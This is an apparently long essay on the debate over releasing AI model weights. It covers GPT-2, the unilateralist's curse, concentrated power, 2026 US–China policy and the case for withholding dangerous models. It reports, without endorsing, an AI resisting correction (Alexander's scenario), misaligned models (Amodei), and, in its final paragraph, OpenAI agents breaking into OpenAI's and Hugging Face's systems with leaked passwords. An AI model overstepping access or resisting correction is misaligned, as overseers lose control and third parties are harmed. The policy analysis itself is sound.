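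Even if knowledge is always good, a trained model is also a working tool, and somebody who downloads one may gain the power to do something without learning anything. AI researchers generally admit that they have little idea what happens inside their models, yet people can still use the models to write propaganda or search through private messages.

Other researchers thought science was powerless and society determined a technology's effects. Noel, a professor who also worked for a large technology company, told Shevlane that even a pen could be used to stab someone in the eye. When asked whether a bomb was better suited to harm than a pen, Noel said no, because a pen's effects depend on things like how many people can read. Salesforce's researchers made a more careful version of this argument when they released CTRL. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while adapting BERT,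 an earlier Google model, to a new task cost about $3. They inferred that later users shape a model's effects more than its makers do.

Robin, a member of OpenAI's policy team, drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in cost. If few people can afford to train a model but almost anyone can afford to adapt it, the laboratory has much influence before it publishes the weights and almost none afterwards. Robin's reasoning is the better of the two for an expensive model, but it is weaker for a cheap one because somebody else will soon train and publish a similar one.

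Some researchers worried more that exaggerated claims would harm science by leading to public disappointment and then to an "AI winter", when funding dries up. Tyler, a PhD student at Cambridge, described two conversations about AI risk, one that researchers have quietly among themselves and another for the public. According to Shevlane, researchers happily told the public that AI systems fail in unexpected ways, but saying publicly that rapid progress was itself a danger was much more controversial. OpenAI broke the unwritten rule against such public warnings when it briefed journalists, and it would have caused offence even if everything it told them was correct.

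The remaining view was that society should take part in the decision. Salesforce wrote that it had sought outside review of CTRL from the Partnership on AI, whose experts drew on values from across society. A member of the Partnership's staff told Shevlane that its partner organisations, many of them non-profits, had taken no part in the review. The staff had supplied a list of questions, including one about what might make the researchers regret publishing a year later. Salesforce answered them in private, sent back a summary of its conclusions, and told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The Partnership's staff never recommended releasing the model. Public involvement is reasonable to want, but in this case the company made the decision alone, as it would have done without the review.

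### Why a claim of danger sounds like a claim to credit

Shevlane points out that a warning also sounds like a claim to a breakthrough. To justify holding a model back, a laboratory has to argue that the model can do something existing models can't, and AI researchers earn credit for building models with new abilities.

Two features of the field make the problem worse. Progress usually comes in small steps spread over many papers, so a claim that one model stands apart looks inflated. And many university researchers already believed that company laboratories were better at marketing and got more citations than they deserved. They would have had reason to be irritated by OpenAI's announcement even if OpenAI had wanted nothing but safety. (Whether it also wanted money or publicity is a separate question.)

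The need to point to something new also affected which dangers people discussed. OpenAI concentrated on fake text because GPT-2 was clearly better than earlier models at writing. A government could also use GPT-2 to monitor what people write, but BERT was about as good for that, so withholding GPT-2 would hardly have mattered. When a danger builds up gradually over many papers, no single laboratory ever has a reason to hold back. Outside assessors with no paper to promote could at least warn people without seeming to seek credit.

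### Suspicion of colleagues

People who call a warning distrustful may mean that it accuses colleagues of planning to misuse the model. A researcher whom OpenAI refused the GPT-2 weights could easily take the refusal that way. But Shevlane describes OpenAI's concern as mainly about information security. An honest university group might still store the weights carelessly or pass them on with few checks, as Zellers did with the largest Grover model.

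The accusation of distrust also confuses the typical researcher with the rare exception. Suppose that 100 groups can each build a harmful model, and that each has only a 1% chance of releasing it. If the groups decide independently, the chance that all 100 hold back is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 63%. Yet anyone who trusted a particular group would be right 99 times out of 100. With 10 groups, the chance of a release is just under 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%. ICML, one of the field's main conferences, accepted papers from nearly 500 organisations in 2020, though few of them could have trained a leading model.

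The same calculation applies to users. If a million people download a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for something terrible, the chance that at least one of them does is again about 63%.

The 1% is only an illustration, and the groups in the example decide independently, which real groups often don't. Several companies held back models in 2019 because OpenAI had done so, and this kind of imitation lowers the risk. The calculation also omits how much damage one release or one user can do. One more spammer makes little difference, so a 63% chance of at least one misuser is no reason to withhold a model like GPT-2. It would be a very good reason to withhold a model that could enable a single misuser to start an epidemic.

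Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that the problem arises even when everybody means well. In their model, several groups can each take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing a discovery. Each group estimates the value of the action to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors, some too high and some too low. If p is the chance that one group wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, and there are N groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

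1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an action's true value is −1, and the errors in each group's estimate of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile and taking it. With four groups, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The most optimistic group decides what happens, even though the average estimate may be quite accurate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

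Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can share their evidence first, as Connor Leahy and OpenAI did in 2019. They can also go along with a group decision they disagree with, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, where the action is as likely to be good as bad, a group on its own should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but if there are four groups, each should wait for an estimate of at least 1.

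One objection is that progress often comes from people who refuse to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that the unilateralist's curse once helped to offset too much deference in science, but that modern science rewards originality and being first. This is true of AI research, where the custom of publishing reinforces the curse.

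None of this shows whether a particular release is harmful. If a release would do good, it helps that many groups can make it, because a single overcautious group can't prevent it.

### Who decides who gets access

Another complaint is that the people giving the warning expect to be trusted with the model but don't trust anyone else with it. OpenAI's staff went on using the full GPT-2 while most researchers could not. The arithmetic does not rebut this complaint, because it is a reason against a hundred groups each deciding for themselves, but not a reason for the developer to decide for all of them.

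In 2019 the EFF doubted that any single research organisation could objectively judge the ethical and policy effects of its own work, and it wanted OpenAI to consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts before restricting a model. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among everyone able to take an action, but they see problems with this. The vote would leave out people who could have built the technology but chose not to because they thought it dangerous, as well as the millions of people who might have to live with the result.

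OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 partly resolved the difficulty by letting outside researchers study the model's behavior without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy. But they could not examine its internal workings, and OpenAI still decided who could use it.

A proper answer would take the decision away from the developer. An independent body could publish its conditions for access in advance, apply them equally to the developer's critics and supporters, explain its refusals, and hear appeals. Researchers who needed the weights could work with them on secured computers, and the developer's staff would follow equally strict security rules. Each restriction would need a review date, since a model that is dangerous today may be ordinary in two years. The Partnership on AI and OpenAI tried out a small part of this at a dinner in March 2019. According to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, the guests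 played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and considered whether to publish its research. People would still have to trust a real panel, but anyone it refused could challenge the decision.

### Trust in the public

People who warn about a tool can also be accused of distrusting the public with it. Jeremy Howard, who had been unsure in 2019 whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, made this argument at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which attacked proposals to license the development of the most capable models. He wrote that for most of history, societies kept dangerous tools such as education and power for a small elite. The thinkers of the Enlightenment took the risk of trusting everyone with schooling and the vote, and Howard wanted people to take the same risk with AI.

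He compared the other side to the French counter-Enlightenment philosopher Joseph de Maistre, who held that man left to himself "is too wicked to be free". He also accused it of "elite panic", sociologists' term for the tendency of people in power to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster and must be controlled.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the charge more bluntly in 2024, saying that many "doomers" hold their views because they don't think people are fundamentally good (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In 2026, after leaving Meta, he told a United Nations audience that limiting access to AI for security reasons was like limiting the printing press in the 15th century. He called this "medieval obscurantism" (speech reproduced in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

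The case for withholding a dangerous model depends on how the worst few people behave, while Howard's evidence about disasters concerns how people usually behave. This optimism may well be right about most people, but someone can share it and still not want everybody to have the means to make a pathogen. The comparison with voting fails for the same reason, because a majority can outvote a malicious voter but can't cancel the harm done by one person who releases a disease. The printing press is a fairer comparison for a model like GPT-2, because propaganda does little harm unless many readers believe it.

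Howard accepted that there would "still be Bad Guys", but argued that most people would use the models to create and protect, and that society would be safer if all its experts could use the best AI to find and counter threats. This is a better argument than the one about human wickedness, but it depends on whether defenders can act in time, which may differ between computer viruses and biological ones. Howard also preferred to guard the places where a model's advice could lead to physical harm. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, he would rather secure the printers than restrict everyone's computers.

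Some researchers who opposed OpenAI's caution also had doubts about the public, since they did not want journalists telling people that AI was advancing dangerously fast. Restricting one kind of model need not imply contempt for anyone, any more than restricting explosives does. Howard's charge is more convincing against a permanent restriction that exempts the companies. Their employees, presumably no more virtuous than the public, would keep the full models while everyone else had only what Howard called "narrow portals".

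## The case for open release as a check on concentrated power

Howard's complaint about "narrow portals" belongs to a wider argument about power, which many supporters of open release consider their strongest. It has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it economic, political and perhaps military power.
2. If the best models stay closed, a handful of companies will hold that power, because few others can afford to train such models.
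3. Those companies may make mistakes, lose their models to thieves or abuse their position.
4. The remedy is wide ownership, since many owners can compete with one another and keep one another in check.

The two sides agree on much of this. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He also takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously.

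Events in 2026 showed the risks of relying on a closed model. Anthropic adopted a policy that allowed its product to give worse answers, without telling them, to people who seemed to be training competing AI systems. It reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. In June, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Businesses that relied on those models had to wait or switch, but if they had downloaded a model, nobody could have turned it off.

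People disagree mostly about the remedy. They dispute whether publishing weights really spreads power, and whether the added danger is worth it.

### From OpenAI's founding to Meta's change of course

When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, they wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and that "probably many is good". Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr Evil. Altman replied that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as the good majority of humans together contain the bad ones. He added that if there were only one supremely powerful AI, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr Evil got hold of it.

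Musk said "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to let as many people as possible have it (Greenspun, 2023, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*). Gizmodo's *Musk's Plan to Save the World From Advanced AI* likened this to the claim that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a harder objection within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr Good, who would test a powerful AI until she was sure of it, and Dr Amoral, who would not bother. If Dr Good published her work along the way, Dr Amoral could download it and switch on the AI first, so the most careless person in the world would determine how soon it was used.

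Alexander agreed that sharing made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But he did not see why a monopoly would be so terrible in that case, since Apple and Google had outcompeted Microsoft despite the dominance of Windows, and governments can break up companies. If AI improved very suddenly, he argued, there would be no time for everyone to get their own. So far AI has come closer to his slow case, with several companies roughly level at the frontier and open-weight models a few months behind. His argument about monopoly also relies on governments wanting to restrain the company, so it is much weaker if officials would rather use the company's AI themselves, for example to watch their own citizens.

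OpenAI later kept its best models closed, though the word "safely" had always allowed it to. Others took up the argument, above all Yann LeCun, then at Meta. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that concentrated power through proprietary AI was a bigger danger than everything else. His main concern was information. He expected people to get most of it through AI assistants, and he wanted many different assistants for the same reason a democracy needs many newspapers.

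LeCun had also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in 2023, along with more than 1,800 other people, including Aaron Gokaslan, who had copied GPT-2 as a student. The signatories warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition, and they called the idea that only tight, proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". But they admitted that people can abuse open models and that they disagreed among themselves about how to manage and release them, so someone could have signed the statement and still wanted to withhold a particular model.

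Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the argument its most prominent corporate backing in July 2024, in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it with Llama 3.1, whose largest version was then close to the best closed models. Zuckerberg wrote that open release would keep power out of the hands of a small number of companies. He also acknowledged that it served Meta's interests. Meta did not sell access to models, so giving one away cost it little, and after years of following Apple's rules on phones, he wanted a platform that no competitor could close.

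He expected governments and other large institutions to limit misuse by bad actors, because these institutions would have similar models and far more computing power to run them on. This is in tension with an argument against concentrated power, since it relies on the biggest institutions remaining the strongest.

A year later Zuckerberg was more selective. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also told investors that some models were becoming too big for most people to use and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. In 2024 he had argued that publishing any one model gave away little in such a competitive field. Meta did not abandon open weights altogether, and its Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal device. But the change exposed a weakness in relying on voluntary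 release, because people who had built on Llama kept their copies but had no claim to its successors.

### The talk of restricting Chinese models

By 2026 Chinese companies had replaced Meta as the main suppliers of strong open-weight models. In July their models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Developers chose them in large part because they were cheap.

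Some American officials had wanted to restrict these models for a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American access without a licence.
- Security agencies considered publishing a warning about the laboratories.
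- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department drafted rules against the models under its powers to protect supply chains.

Colleagues who feared stifling innovation killed all four.

Moonshot revived the idea of open release as a check on concentrated power when it launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Kratsios called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to doing it covertly on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

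The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, adds that senior officials discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, wrote that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly" in revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

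### The letter of 24 July 2026

On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft also put on its website. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that the letter never mentions China. The signatories began by writing that many people in the 1980s believed software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, yet open-source software now supports most of the internet and much of the American military's work. The comparison is loose, because people can't read weights the way they can read source code.

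Supporters of open release argue that open weights create competition among chip makers, cloud companies and application builders as well as model developers. A business can use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay frontier-model prices only for hard problems.

This is the best-supported part of the letter. Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives the example of Lindy, an AI assistant company that replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. Krikorian's *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) cites a Mozilla report finding that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money. Krikorian is Mozilla's technology chief and Mozilla signed the letter, so the figures come from an interested party, but they are consistent with customers moving to cheaper models.

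The signatories also argued that open weights give customers control. They said an organisation gets privacy, the freedom to fine-tune, and some protection against losing what it has built if a supplier raises prices or changes its terms.

Their claims about safety were bolder. They wrote that attackers can breach or misuse closed models, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a "single point of failure". They also made the common argument that outsiders with the weights can find flaws and develop safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never sought a ban, and that he agreed with them about competition and control but not about safety.

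Anthropic's three weeks offline suggest that the point about single failures deserves some weight. But a popular open-weight model can also be a single point of failure, since thousands of products may share its flaws.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can undo a release and modified versions are hard to trace. They concluded that prohibition was the wrong response, and asked instead for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for most products but a poor fit for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the weights could not be recalled once the harm had been demonstrated. The letter opposes banning a whole category of models, but leaves open whether a developer should ever withhold one.

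They also asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared data sets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They wanted targeted legal action against unlawful copying of closed models, without broad limits on distillation.

*Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the letter's launch on 24 July, when about 25 companies had signed it. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, and PPC Land counted 77 organisations by about 27 July. Amazon joined on 28 July but said parts of the letter "need further definition over time", according to Capital Brief. The August version lists about 270 signatories. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline.

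Most signatories stood to gain. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and that companies such as the coding platform Replit build products on other firms' models and want them cheap. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain because it competes with those models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared the government would dictate which models companies could offer.

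This makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how safe open release is, but it doesn't make the economic argument wrong. If customers support open release because they want lower prices, that is good evidence that open models lower them.

The campaign seems to have worked. According to the Times, after the outcry officials turned to making American models more competitive. In August the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for testing closed models before release, with a clause that nothing in it should restrict open models already released. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

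### Would restrictions leave the field to China?

The argument about concentrated power also applies to countries. If the United States limits open release at home, people elsewhere will use Chinese models, and so will anyone who wants to misuse one. Frank argues that foreign models will remain available whatever is required of American developers. China's leaders have seen the opportunity, and Xi Jinping presented China as the champion of openness at a Shanghai conference a week before Huang's post.

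In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) turns this into an argument about safety. The United States has, by one estimate, three-quarters of the world's computing capacity, and it leads in safety research. Hedlin thinks it is therefore best placed to invent safeguards that users cannot remove, and to spread them by publishing models that contain them. Hedlin also argues that having frontier open-weight models would strengthen the US negotiating position, because if American companies had none, China could dismiss a proposal for joint safety standards as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry.

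Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also wants federal agencies to favour such models where they suit the work, and closed laboratories to sell the right to distil their models.

This reasoning is convincing for American models that are no better than the Chinese models already available, because withholding the American ones would achieve little. It is much weaker for an American model that is well ahead. Nobody can download a Chinese equivalent until a Chinese laboratory builds one, whereas publishing the American weights would give every laboratory the model immediately. Hedlin's plan also assumes that researchers will find safeguards that still work after release.

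The supply of Chinese models isn't guaranteed either. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API. If officials applied it to published weights, foreigners might be able to use the best Chinese models through an API but not download them.

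American policy has a similar effect. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

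The United States had not banned Chinese models by mid-October, as Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Congress was considering narrower measures. One bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them. An American firm that fine-tuned one of these models could lose its military customers, even though it held the weights and ran them on its own machines.

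### What the weights do not give their owners

Having a model's weights does not give someone the means to build its successor. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, note that the data, staff and computing power needed for a leading model are increasingly available to only a few organisations. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a very capable tool but still depends on Moonshot for the next one.

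Users with access to the same weights can also have very different amounts of computing power. A cloud company can run thousands of copies of a model when a university struggles to run one. If open-weight models trail the best closed model by three to eight months, its owner has that long to use its advantage alone. That lead may not matter much in selling office software, but it could be decisive in a military contest or in using AI to design better AI.

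Krikorian thinks power is moving from the models to what he calls the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can read, remember and do. A customer with years of records stored in one company's harness may be unable to leave, even if excellent models are free. He compares such customers to farmers who own their tractors but not the keys to the tractors' software.

Asawa and Gonzalez describe a dilemma. A frontier model with open weights would spread power, but nobody yet has a way to enforce safeguards on it. A weaker open model avoids that danger but leaves the leading companies as powerful as before. They are probably too pessimistic about weaker models, which already limit what those companies can charge. But lower prices do little to stop a company or a government from abusing a model that nobody else has.

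Asawa and Gonzalez reject the choice between releasing models unsafely and leaving them under the control of a few powerful companies. Laboratories supply much of the evidence for danger because they know most about their own models, and they could use the same evidence to win rules that hamper competitors. Outside testing is of limited use while the laboratories decide who gets access, what testers may study and how much they may publish. Asawa and Gonzalez want permanent public-interest institutions, funded by government, industry and philanthropists, whose researchers could study closed models under secure conditions and advise lawmakers independently. They compare this to medicine, where the company that develops a drug does not approve it.

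Konwinski's "research commons" would go further and give independent scientists the computing power to work at the frontier themselves. He admits the commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards new methods.

Both proposals would spread knowledge of advanced AI more reliably than they would spread ownership of it. Asawa and Gonzalez say that open science need not always mean publishing weights, so the public might still use the most powerful models through somebody else's interface. The commons would also need someone to decide when a model was too dangerous to publish, and enough money to avoid turning to investors. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that today's leading laboratories started with much the same mission and added for-profit arms when costs grew.

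## The case for withholding the most dangerous models

The public institutions that Asawa and Gonzalez want could set conditions for using a closed model, but they would have nothing to control once its weights were public. People who want the most dangerous models to stay closed argue roughly as follows:

1. Some models will be able to help people cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or disabling a power grid.
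2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor all its users, keep its safeguards in place or recall it.
3. For some of these harms, defence is slower than attack, so giving everyone the model will not protect people in time.
4. Models past some level of danger should therefore stay closed, at least until defences catch up.

There is already a grim example of the second step. In a talk called *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who generate images of child sexual abuse prefer open models. They can run these models offline on their own devices, with little chance of moderation or detection. The other steps are harder to establish, and people who accept the conclusion disagree about how dangerous a model must be before it is withheld and who should have to prove that a model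 is below that threshold.

### The warnings before GPT-2

The early warnings were more about accidents than misuse. Alexander began his 2015 reply to OpenAI's founders with a parable. In it, a group of elites in the 1920s fears that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Their physicists invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in building it blows up the whole hemisphere. The group sends instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

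Alexander's scenario of a race between Dr Good and Dr Amoral does not depend on anyone being malicious. He feared that a powerful AI would pursue a goal its makers had got slightly wrong, much as Google Maps occasionally directed drivers over a cliff. Google could patch its maps, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist correction. Developers would have to find such faults early, through the long testing that Dr Amoral would skip.

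Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted part of this argument in an early email quoted by Willison (2024). The email discussed a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability. Sutskever agreed that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, but thought sharing was right until then, partly because it helped with recruitment.

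Nick Bostrom, who had helped to describe the unilateralist's curse, made a more careful version of the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017. He used "openness" mostly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If every laboratory has the same methods, the race between them will be closer. Suppose the leading laboratory finishes an advanced AI but needs another six months to make it controllable. It can stop to do that work if it has a year's lead, but if a rival is only a month behind, stopping means giving up the lead to someone who may be less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of the AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

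Bostrom also explained why many owners of AI might not keep one another in check the way Altman had hoped. If it became cheap to engineer a microorganism that wrecks the natural environment, while protection against it remained prohibitively expensive, each additional group able to make it would raise the chance that one of them released it, through war, blackmail or an accident. Having many AIs would not necessarily help either, because those based on the same published design might all have the same flaw.

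Bostrom still thought that almost any kind of openness was desirable in the near term, and that sharing safety techniques was good at any time. A laboratory could publish its early work and withhold later work, which is the plan Sutskever's email describes. But Bostrom saw a drawback in this, because a laboratory that is free to withhold later work has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI.

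Not everyone worried about AI safety agreed with Alexander and Bostrom. Krakovna (2016) reported a disagreement within the AI safety community in *Clopen AI*, and thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create human-level AI. Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, which a careless individual would not have.

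Hibbard's reply has held up well. In August 2026 Alexander wrote that he and other early critics had not known how much computing power AI would need, and had imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak. Anyone with that algorithm could have run their own frontier laboratory, whereas people who download today's weights can use a model but can't build its successor. The argument about careless competitors is therefore weaker for published weights than it was for published methods. Misuse remains a danger and is now the main argument for withholding models.

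### From nuclear weapons to risk assessments

In February 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for a ban on open-source models and said that releasing big ones was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). According to Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too*, he also used the line in that headline to mock Yann LeCun during an argument on X about AI and human extinction.

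Hinton's comparison is fair in that a dangerous technology is very hard to take back once many people have it. It is misleading in that a bomb is a finished weapon, while someone who gets advice on making a pathogen still has to find the materials and do the laboratory work. It also doesn't help anyone decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues examined general-purpose models that perform a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. They thought open release had done more good than harm so far, and that existing models had arguably not reached the level of extreme risk. But they considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might reach it.

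Seger and colleagues, drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, argue that ordinary software is a poor guide to releasing advanced AI. Publishing a program's code often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers could probably have found the flaws anyway, programmers can usually fix a flaw completely, and automatic updates carry the fix to users. In their view, these conditions mostly don't hold for advanced AI. Attackers learn much more from the weights than they could have discovered without them. Developers don't understand their models well enough to find the source of many failures, so their fixes tend to be partial.

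Users may also have a reason to refuse the fix. A normal security update protects the person who installs it, but a safety update often stops a model from doing something, and users who want it to do that will keep the old version. Seger and colleagues conclude that open release tends to favour attackers, but they call this conclusion tentative because the balance depends on the model, its uses and what the developer publishes.

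The cost of AI gives little protection once a model's weights are public. By one estimate, Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on training the largest Llama 2 model, while running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. A mass propaganda campaign would require many answers from the model, but finding a single critical flaw in a power company's software might require only a few.

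Seger and colleagues suggest replacing the open release of a dangerous model's weights with staged release, access for independently chosen auditors, and rewards for people who report dangerous behaviour. They answer the argument about concentrated power by separating four things people mean by "democratising" AI: letting more people develop it, use it, profit from it or govern it. Open weights help most with development and least with governance. The public can also benefit from a model without having it. For example, a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons might stay in a controlled laboratory while everyone gets the drugs. This shares the medical benefits but leaves power with whoever runs the laboratory, so Seger and colleagues also want democratic oversight of developers and laws to enforce safety measures.

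Under their proposal, developers would first assess a model's risks, including what people could do with it after fine-tuning, and withhold it if the risks outweighed the benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is stricter, recommending that a model be opened only when there is credible evidence that people can effectively reduce its risks. An inconclusive assessment would therefore be enough to keep a model closed, which matters a lot when tests for dangerous abilities are new and unreliable.

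### Amodei's position in July 2026

When Anthropic didn't sign the open letter of July 2026, critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

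His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with that danger. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry.

He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves might be seriously misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights could increase these risks. But forbidding American companies from using Chinese models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

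Amodei also wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation. He thought all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should be required to undergo safety testing before release, covering cyberattacks, biology and alignment. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. Amodei thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

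He disputed the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In his example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, had shown. Scientists with the same model might design a vaccine sooner, but testing it, manufacturing it and giving it to billions of people would still take time.

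This is the best example of defence being slower than attack. It doesn't show that any current model makes the attack feasible, and Amodei wanted to settle such questions by testing.

His three measures don't include a rule for models that fail the tests. Stricter filters and monitoring might be enough for a closed model, but not for an open-weight one. If developers could not publish the weights of a model that failed, mandatory testing would in effect ban dangerous open-weight models, though not open-weight models as a category. Alexander called Anthropic's statement "ambiguous" and noted that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Restricting chips and distillation would also slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in these measures even without a ban.

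### Brockman's warning and the value of a head start

In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models but did not call for restrictions on them. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had recently used unknown software flaws and leaked passwords to break into the company's own research systems and then those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking ability and that ordinary attackers would gain similar abilities in the coming months.

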